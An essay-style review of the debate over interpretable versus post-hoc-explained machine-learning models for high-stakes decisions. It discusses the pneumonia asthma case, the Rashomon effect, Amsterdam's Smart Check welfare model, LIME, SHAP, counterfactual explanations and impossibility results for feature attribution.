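In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which is a simple weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.)

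A less accurate program that learned if–then rules had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that had lowered their death rate.

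The researchers were sure that the neural network had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew how to correct this, for instance by retraining the network without the asthma field, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women had survived more often because they received more care. So they chose logistic regression. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could change that weight by hand.

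Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project and found the asthma pattern again. They also found, as the original researchers had not, that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. The heart rate curve looked so odd that they checked the data and found no values between 40 and 120, apparently because normal heart rates had been recorded as zero. Doctors can redraw or delete any curve in the model that they distrust.

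This is strong evidence that reading a model can prevent harm. But nothing in the model marked the asthma curve as a mistake. People recognised it because they already knew that asthma is dangerous, and they had to work out the cause themselves, much as MYCIN's users had to know about teeth. Whether the curve is a mistake also depends on what the model is for. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that the unrepaired model works well for a health insurer, which wants to predict what happens to patients under the care they normally get.

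### Many good models for the same data

Rudin also has a theoretical argument for expecting accurate readable models to exist. It starts from the observation that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as

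R = {f ∈ F such that L(f) ≤ L(f\*) + ε}

where F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the error of model f, f\* is the best model and ε is the extra error one is willing to accept.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which this set must contain a simple model. The models are treated as points in a space, with similar models close together. If the set is large enough to hold several separate balls of radius δ, and every complex model has a simple one within δ of it, then each ball contains a simple model. The set therefore contains at least as many simple models as balls. According to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), the set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy. If illness and luck partly determine who repays a loan, no model can predict repayment very well, and many models will predict it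 about equally well.

Measuring the set directly is usually impractical. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several quite different algorithms on the data. If they all score about the same, the set is probably large, and a simple model is worth looking for.

The argument does not cover data where the set is small. "Simple" also has a mathematical meaning here, such as a polynomial of lower degree, which a loan officer may not find readable. Because the argument relies on noise, it is most persuasive for outcomes that no model predicts well, and one might ask whether decisions about individuals should then be based on any prediction.

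The existence of many equally accurate models also complicates giving people a reason for a decision. *Can we Agree?* notes that these models may rely on different inputs. One model might refuse an applicant because of her short credit history, another might refuse her because of her debts, and a third might accept her. A readable model can show her accurately how it reached a refusal, but that doesn't explain why the lender chose it over the model that would have accepted her. Rudin considers the freedom to choose an advantage because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. That seems right, but the lender must then justify its choice of model as well.

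### What reading costs in accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. She says that for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or income, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex models and much simpler ones.

Rudin's most quoted evidence is that the three rules from Broward County have error rates similar to those of COMPAS. This weakens the case for COMPAS, but it does not test complex models, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin herself thinks people could read it if the company published it. The comparison shows only that secrecy and 130 entries did not make COMPAS more accurate in that county.

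A 2018 credit-scoring contest is better evidence. The organisers, including the scoring company FICO, asked entrants to build an opaque model that predicted default and then explain it. One team instead submitted an additive model, which predicted as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

Readable models also do well in medical comparisons. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The neural network from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, so the readable model roughly matched it. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues compared how well ten models predicted, from a survey of 442,067 Americans, who had ever had a heart attack. An EBM scored 0.8430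 and the best opaque model 0.8440. Removing two questions whose answers largely reflected an existing diagnosis lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best model and the worst. The EBM also processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the best opaque model took 19 minutes.

Readable models do less well in broader comparisons. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods across 51 datasets with Elo ratings, as in chess, treating each dataset as a game. The EBM's rating was 1292 after tuning, against 1532 for LightGBM, a popular program that adds up many decision trees. On the usual Elo scale, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four datasets out of five. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM. If the EBM got 10% of decisions wrong, a 14.4% reduction would lower that to about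 8.6%, or about 14,000 fewer mistakes in a million decisions.

Opaque models have since improved. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that tabular foundation models hold the top places in the October 2026 standings. Developers train these neural networks on many other tables, so they can make predictions for a new table without further training. LightGBM has dropped to 25th of 99 methods on the TabArena datasets, and the best method on each dataset now has 17.1% less error than LightGBM. EBMs were already behind LightGBM in 2025, so they have probably fallen further behind the leaders.

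However, rankings can make small differences look large. On the four datasets in *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), foundation models were typically less than one percentage point more accurate than well-tuned tree programs, and on one dataset a leading foundation model was 1.7 points less accurate.

The accuracy lost by using a readable model also varies a great deal from one dataset to another. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using an accuracy score that runs from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight. On five of the datasets, either logistic regression or a decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost, another strong tree-based program. On the other two, the better of these simple models trailed by 0.10 and 0.19. Finding out which datasets had the larger gaps required trying both kinds of model.

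The most accurate "readable" models are not always easy to read. Caruana and colleagues' model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, and they illustrated it with the top six terms for each of three patients. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that EBM surfaces for pairs of inputs are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike's alternative restricts each surface to a simple shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models without pairs and came close to those with pairs. A hospital that wants a model its doctors can check may therefore have to give up a little more accuracy than the EBM results suggest.

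Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Taken literally, this would forbid little, because vendors could often point to a small advantage for the opaque model on some measure. Rudin's weaker proposal, which fits the evidence better, would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A bank would then have to try a readable model first, and if it still preferred an opaque one that was half a percentage point more accurate, it would have to explain why that gain mattered more than being able to follow the calculation.

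### Images, text and language models

All of this concerns data in tables. In a photograph, each input is the brightness or colour of a single pixel, and a rule about one pixel would not explain a decision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) observes that deep neural networks generally perform best when data is plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tables, especially small ones. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision and that there is no clear definition of a readable model for images.

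She still thinks that people can make such networks partly readable. In her example, a network identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs. It finds that the head resembles one clay-colored sparrow's and the throat resembles another's, then adds up the weighted similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A person can see which throats the network matched, but not why it rates them as similar, because the network learned its own measure of similarity.

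*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) applies a similar idea to tables, basing each prediction on a weighted average of past cases. A loan applicant could learn whose records counted against her, but she would still want to know why the model treated those people as similar to her.

Readable models are even less useful for text. No points table can summarise a medical history or answer an applicant's letter, and the language models that can do so have billions of weights. An organisation could use a language model only to extract a few facts from the letter, such as income and missed payments, and then score those facts with a points table. A clerk could check the facts against the letter and redo the sum. But somebody would have to decide in advance which facts count. If the applicant explains that she missed the payments while she was in hospital,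 and the table has no row for that, her explanation won't affect her score.

### Smart Check

A readable model can still treat people unjustly. In 2019, Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that would pick out welfare applications to investigate. The Netherlands had just learned that its government, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and the city wanted to do better. According to Lighthouse Reports' investigation *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city chose an explainable algorithm, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), over more opaque ones. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, but not sex, nationality or age.

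*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw that the Pulitzer Center republished, describes how the city tested the model. In a first test in 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city's analysts gave some past cases in the training data more weight and others less, and the difference in wrongful flags between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, which now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others and women more often than men. It also flagged more people than planned. The city ended the pilot that November and went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found were also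 biased.

Accounts differ on how well the model performed in the pilot. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found the model no more effective than caseworkers. According to both, the city could not rule out discrimination.

The city caught the problem by counting the wrongful flags in each group after investigators had checked the flagged applications, as Lighthouse Reports explains in its methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Rudin's supporters would probably credit the city's ability to read the model, but the city could have done the same count with an opaque one. Reading the 15 curves could at most have raised a suspicion, because sex and nationality were not among the inputs. The journalists later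 found, also by counting, that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents, a group the city had not tested for.

Lighthouse Reports could not easily say why the bias had reversed, even though it could read the model. The threshold probably caused some of the excess flags, since more than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

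The heart-attack study offers slightly more support for readable models. With a single threshold for everyone, the EBM detected 75.4% of past heart attacks in women and 89.0% in men, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. Bin Tareaf and colleagues could see in the EBM how sex interacted with age, general health and smoking. Deleting all the terms that involved sex still left a gap of about four percentage points. Further editing reduced the gap to one point, but setting separate thresholds for women and men did the same without requiring a readable model.

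Reading a model also cannot settle what counts as fair. Smart Check's first version was harder on non-Dutch applicants by one measure and on Dutch applicants by another. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, however, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch had done nothing to warrant an investigation. The city chose to equalise the first pair of figures. Its justification, which it had to supply from outside the model, was that a groundless investigation harms the person who undergoes it.

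Openness did help in one respect. In late 2021, the city presented the model and its inputs to the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients. The council objected to the use of year of birth, and the city removed potentially discriminatory inputs. Raising that objection required a list of inputs, which a city can also publish for an opaque model. In March 2022, the council raised an objection that would apply to any model. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through an algorithm was disproportionate.

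## The view that an opaque model can be explained afterwards

Supporters of post-hoc explanation want to use the most accurate model available, even if it is opaque. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that on large modern datasets the most accurate models are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. Like Rudin, they think the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For a complex model, they propose a simpler "explanation model" that approximates it.

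Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that people can get a useful explanation without learning how the model works inside. They want explanations to help a person understand a decision, give her grounds to contest it and tell her what she could change to get a different one. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because she earns £30,000 a year, and that it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. She can check that the lender has her income right and try to reach £45,000, and the lender doesn't have to reveal its trade secrets.

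Explaining a decision afterwards works with any model and does not reduce its accuracy. But the explanation helps the applicant only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output.

### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the three computer scientists introduced a method called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". A curved surface looks almost flat from close up, and a complicated model may likewise behave simply for cases that closely resemble one another. To explain one output, LIME goes through five steps:

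1. Describe the case in terms a person can read, such as which words occur in a message or which patches make up a photograph.
2. Create thousands of variants by removing some words or greying out some patches at random.
3. Run the opaque model on each variant and record the output.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is larger the more the variant resembles the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum with only a few terms to these outputs, and report the terms.

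In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the opaque model, z is a variant, z′ is its readable description, πₓ(z) is its weight and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. With 5,000 variants, explaining a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes.

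Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that classified messages as being about atheism or Christianity. The model correctly classified 94% of the messages it had not seen before, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

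"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. A list of image patches cannot explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone belongs to the whole picture. And if a model's behaviour changes sharply even among very similar cases, no weighted sum will fit it well, though LIME can measure how bad the fit is and report that to the user.

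### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, produces another kind of feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the output. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. SHAP applies this rule to the inputs, dividing among them the difference between the model's output for a given case and a base value, the output expected without knowing anything about the case.

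Imagine revealing an applicant's details one at a time to someone who keeps updating a guess at the output. Each detail gets credit for the change it causes. Because that change can depend on which details came before, SHAP averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. M is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the expected output when only the inputs in S are known. Twenty inputs can form more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the result from a sample of them.

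Lundberg and Lee show that only one method of this additive kind has three attractive properties. The shares and the base value add up exactly to the output. An input missing from the case gets no share. If a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share does not fall.

This result takes v as given, however, and someone must still decide how to treat unknown inputs. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output over cases that match the known inputs, so an input can get a share even if the model never uses it. For example, if a model uses income but not postcode, and people in some postcodes earn more, learning the postcode changes the expected output. A common alternative fills in the unknown inputs from other people's records without checking that they are consistent with the known ones. This gives unused inputs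 no share, but it can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with a thirty-year credit history.

### A loan that requires two things

Suppose a lender grants loans only to applicants with both a good income and a good credit history. The output is 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal. One applicant has neither, and the lender explains the refusal by comparing her with an approved applicant, who has both.

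The comparison starts at 1. Revealing her low income brings the output down to 0, and revealing her poor credit history then makes no difference. In the other order, her history brings the output down to 0 and her income makes no difference. Averaging the two orders gives each factor a share of −0.5. This is a reasonable division, because either factor alone is enough for a refusal. But if only her income improved, the lender would still refuse her over her credit history, and the applicant might well conclude from the shares that a better income would get her part of the way to a loan.

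A second applicant has a good income and a poor history. Her shares depend on whom the lender compares her with:

| Comparison (the baseline) | Share for income | Share for credit history |
|---|---|---|
| An approved applicant, with both | 0 | −1 |
| An applicant with neither | 0 | 0 |
| The average of a pool* | +0.125 | −0.375 |

Half the pool have a good income, half have a good history, and the two are unrelated, so the lender approves a quarter.

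The first row explains why she did worse than someone who got the loan. In the second row, the lender would refuse both people, so there is no difference to explain. Her credit history therefore gets a share of zero, although it is the only thing keeping her from getting the loan. The third row explains why her result is below the pool's approval rate.

All three rows apply the formula correctly to the same applicant and model. The formula cannot determine which baseline is appropriate, so someone has to choose it. A lender who wants to avoid discussing credit histories could choose the one in the second row.

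LIME's results depend on a similar choice about how quickly the weights fall as variants become less like the original. For the applicant with neither factor, LIME could fit a weighted sum to the four possible combinations of income and history. If all four count equally, each factor gets a coefficient of 0.5. If each changed factor cuts a combination's weight to a quarter, both coefficients drop to 0.2. Neither result shows that she needs both factors, because a weighted sum cannot express that.

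### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation works better for this loan. The applicant has neither factor and the nearest approved case has both, so the lender would tell her that both have to change.

To find such a case in a learned model, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and change the inputs. They look for the altered case x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

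Here x is the real case, y′ is the desired output and d is the distance between the real case and the altered one. The first term penalises missing the desired output, and the second penalises large changes. In practice, the program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from different random points can produce several different counterfactuals.

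The distance is where human judgement comes in. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies (its median absolute deviation, or MAD) and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by earning £15,000 more or by having a credit history four years longer. If the median absolute deviations (MADs) are £10,000 for income and two years for credit history, dividing each change by its MAD gives distances of 1.5 and 2, so the method selects the higher income. If the other people in the data have more similar incomes, with a MAD of £5,000, the distance for income rises to 3 and the method selects the longer credit history, even though the applicant and the model are the same.

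Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam score. They looked for the smallest change to one black student's inputs that would have given her an average prediction. Her grade average was 2.4 and her exam score was 28.5. When they measured the change by plain squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 4.8, which is beyond the normal range, and an exam score of 29.4. When they adjusted for how much each input varies, the answer was a grade average of 2.6 and an exam score of 35.7. Both answers also changed the student's race to white.

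That change is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it includes only some of the things the output depends on. They expect large statistical comparisons to be better at uncovering systematic bias, which fits what happened in Amsterdam. They also recommend giving people several counterfactuals to choose from.

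### Saliency maps that ignore the model

Saliency maps, a common way to explain image models, highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depend on the model at all.

One test replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the new maps with the original. The other shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Both procedures destroy what the network had learned about the images, so a map that explains what it learned should change.

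Two of the methods passed: the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which uses the last of the network's image-processing layers. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values during the calculation, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. Their maps stayed almost the same when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. A map like this can look convincing because it outlines the bird in the photograph, but it would do so whatever the network had learned.

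Integrated gradients is a popular method that adds up gradients between a baseline image and the real one. After several layers had random weights, the bird was still visible in its map, but whether a pixel counted for or against the label was no longer related to the original map. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed this change.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the test depends on the images and the task. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right one and passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some purposes.

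Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, whose maps changed a great deal when its weights were randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about which pixels mattered.

### Methods that contradict each other

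For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods, and 21 had seen methods disagree about the same prediction. In one participant's case, a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal according to one method and counted against refusal according to another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, which had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The disagreement was worse for a model that classified news articles. Among the 11 words that each method ranked highest, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same place less than 10% of the time.

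The methods' agreement was both highest and lowest on images. When LIME and SHAP both ranked large patches of an image, their rank correlation was about 0.90 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Two gradient-based methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. On the whole, the methods seemed to disagree more when models were more complex and had more inputs, which is when people most need an explanation.

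In a separate survey, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. For the applicant with neither a good income nor a good history, a method that changes one factor at a time gives each factor a score of zero, while SHAP with the approved baseline gives each −0.5. Both scores are correct, but if a lender reports either one simply as the factor's "importance", the reader cannot tell what it measures.

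*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. That would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What mathematics rules out

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's chance of approval from her income alone. It gives her 0.4, and the average in the comparison group is 0.6. SHAP divides the difference among the model's inputs, and income is the only input, so its share is −0.2. The share measures how her estimate compares with the group's average, so it is −0.2 whether another £1,000 of income would raise her chance or lower it.

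Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which SHAP and integrated gradients both have. First, the shares assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline average. Second, if the model adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's share depends only on that input's own effect.

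The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood in question, such as incomes far from the applicant's. It further assumes that the possible models are flexible enough to show any of the behaviours being considered inside the neighbourhood and to vary freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually flexible enough, but models that only take a weighted sum of their inputs are not.

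Now suppose someone sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as income rises. Call the chance of correctly detecting a fall the sensitivity, and the chance of correctly recognising a rise the specificity, both for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no way of reading the attribution can beat that trade-off. The proof works by changing the model's behaviour far from the applicant, which can produce any attribution without changing its behaviour near her.

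The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so SHAP might still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They tested whether explanation methods could predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

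These results also matter outside computer science. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That inference is unsafe, because the second loan applicant's credit history decided her case even though its share was zero under one baseline.

More recent work has confirmed the problem and shown what could fix it. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Before receiving the explanation, a person knows which family the model belongs to and what it outputs for one applicant. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that remain possible. They measure complexity by how well models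 in the set could fit random noise.

They prove that many popular explanations fail this test when the model can be arbitrarily complex. Gradients and counterfactuals are uninformative if all one knows is that the model is a smooth function. SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited size. A counterfactual saying that £45,000 would have been enough tells the applicant the decision at only one other income, and a sufficiently irregular model could still refuse her at £46,000.

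An applicant does not always need an explanation that meets this standard. "You would have got the loan if you earned £45,000" is true of the model and may be what she wanted to know. But people rarely end up earning the exact figure they planned for. If she reapplies earning £47,000 and with one more credit card, the counterfactual gives her no assurance that she will get the loan.

Günther and colleagues describe two remedies. The developer can disclose a limit on the model, such as how fast its output can change or how deep its trees are. Alternatively, the developer can guarantee that the explanation holds for all cases close to the applicant's, for instance by stating that any income between £45,000 and £60,000 would have been enough if the rest of the file had stayed the same. Either way, the explanation becomes informative because the model is simple in some respect, at least near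 the applicant. Günther and colleagues suspect that a model with useful explanations for everyone has to be simple already. If so, this view is closer to Rudin's than it looks.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of closely correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose salary and monthly bank deposits rise and fall together, and one model relies mainly on salary while an equally accurate one relies mainly on deposits. A faithful ranking changes from one model to the other, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, and a ranking that leaves the two inputs unordered is incomplete. The central proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it.

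The Rashomon effect also means that explanations can change over time. A lender may retrain its model every few months without any change in accuracy. An applicant who asks twice might then get two different main reasons, both faithful to the model in use at the time.

### When the explainer has something to hide

LIME and SHAP both test a model on artificial cases, which often look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this with a model that discriminates against real people but appears unbiased when tested. Using data on reoffending, crime and credit, they built models that decided purely by race or sex, then disguised them in this way. LIME and SHAP mostly attributed the disguised models' decisions to harmless inputs, though LIME was easier to fool. Researchers have been working on defences,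 and *SHLIME* (2025) is a recent attempt.

Deceiving people like this takes deliberate fraud, which an inspector might discover by reading the code. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that there is a more troubling problem, which can arise without anyone cheating. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a team debugging its own model, from adversarial ones, in which the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things. A bank that has refused a loan may expect the applicant to use its explanation against it, so it has an incentive to choose, from the many explanations available, the one that is hardest to contest.

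Bordt and colleagues use simple public datasets to show how many explanations a single decision can have. On German credit data with 20 inputs, an ordinary opaque model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. The explanations also depended on the choice of model. For a typical person about whom two models reached the same decision, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On diabetes data, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but the SHAP explanations of a shared prediction could be quite different for each model.

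The bank can also choose the comparison group. In an artificial example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues calculated SHAP shares for one person, first against her own group and then against everyone. Switching groups moved almost all the credit from one input to the other. An outsider would find it hard to object to either comparison, because each is reasonable in itself.

An outsider may not be able to tell from a model's explanations whether it has learned anything. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on real breast-cancer diagnoses, which it predicted with 96% accuracy, and the same kind of model on random diagnoses. The two models' SHAP charts were hard to tell apart.

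Bordt and colleagues conclude that complicated models have no single true reason for a decision, so no explanation can report it. That seems too strong as a general claim. The first applicant's refusal does have a true reason, which is that the lender requires both factors and she has neither. A large model's full reason can exist even if it is far too long for anyone to read. They are still right in practice that any explanation short enough to read omits most of the calculation, and that the bank decides what to omit.

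Applicants might try to check the bank's explanations by pooling their letters and looking for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies whether this could work. It treats an explanation as a claim that the model follows a simple rule within a region around the applicant. To test the claim, an auditor needs to see the model's decisions about other people in that region, and there may not be any. If a region covers a tenth of the range of each of ten inputs, and applicants are spread evenly over the whole range, only one applicant in ten billion would fall inside it.

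Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more cases as the regions get smaller, and that the number can become impractically large when there are many inputs. Their proof covers LIME and gradient methods but not SHAP, which has no defined region where its shares are supposed to hold. They conclude that groups of users cannot do this auditing and that an auditor needs greater access to the model.

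An examiner with that access has less need for the bank's explanations. Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to ignore them and test the model directly, for example by comparing how it treats different groups. This is sound advice for detecting discrimination, but it does not help the applicant, who cannot run the model and still wants to know what to change.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept most of these findings and make a more modest claim. Their strongest case is that it helps developers find bugs. When LIME pointed to the word "Posting", the developers could look the word up in the training data, remove it and train the model again. A false lead would have wasted a little of their time, but this one was correct and exposed a model that would have failed in use. Bordt and colleagues agree that the methods are useful here and in scientific research,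 where everyone wants the same thing. A refused applicant has no similar way to test what the bank tells her.

Another reply is to ask narrower questions and answer them by running the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this themselves. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing an input by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%, for a model whose output never changes faster than its inputs. For one input, n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least

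1 − (1 − 2ε/δ)ⁿ

where ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05. Five trials are enough for a probability of 92%, and the test never reports an effect that is not there. The cost rises steeply when several inputs may act together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels where a hospital's watermark might appear on an X-ray, a probability above 90% takes roughly 20,000 trials. A computer can often manage that, though not for hundreds of inputs at once.

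Explaining the loan decision takes far less work. A single run of the model shows that a good income alone would not have been enough, and this result is exact.

Defenders can also insist that anyone who reports SHAP values state the baseline. "Compared with the average approved applicant, your credit history lowered your score by this much" is a definite claim that an auditor can check by redoing the calculation. Stating the baseline removes the ambiguity in the table of shares, but people may still treat a share as advice about what to change.

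Counterfactuals are the strongest of these explanations, because a lender can check them against the model itself. Before sending the letter, it can enter an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 and confirm that the model approves the loan. It can also try a range of incomes, which partly provides the assurance that Günther and colleagues ask for. But it should also adjust any other inputs that would realistically change with income. If the applicant can earn £45,000 only by moving to a new job, her time with her employer drops to zero, and the model may refuse her for that instead. The check also holds only for the model that the lender tested, so if the lender retrains it before she applies again, she can rely on the letter only if the lender has agreed to honour it.

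## The view that proven reliability is enough

Doctors began prescribing aspirin for pain in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until the pharmacologist John Vane found the mechanism in 1971. They have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since the mid-twentieth century, though how it steadies mood is still uncertain. Few patients would want a doctor to withhold either drug until someone could explain it. Some philosophers think organisations should treat opaque software the same way, by testing it thoroughly and then using it if it does better than the alternatives.

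### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex London gave this argument its best-known form in 2019. London accepts that experts in some fields should explain their decisions. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will bear its load, because engineers know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical knowledge has much larger gaps, and the theory behind a treatment is often weaker than the evidence that the treatment works. Doctors have also had explanations that turned out to be wrong. For decades, surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it from women with breast cancer, on the theory that taking out more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers also tested large doses of beta-carotene and vitamin A, expecting them to protect people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial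 early because the people taking the supplements were getting more lung cancer and dying more often.

London concludes that a general demand for explanations harms patients whenever it makes a hospital choose a less accurate system. Suppose 500 women in 100,000 have breast cancer, and a readable model finds 75% of the cancers while an opaque one finds 80% (invented figures). A hospital that chose the readable model would miss 25 more cancers.

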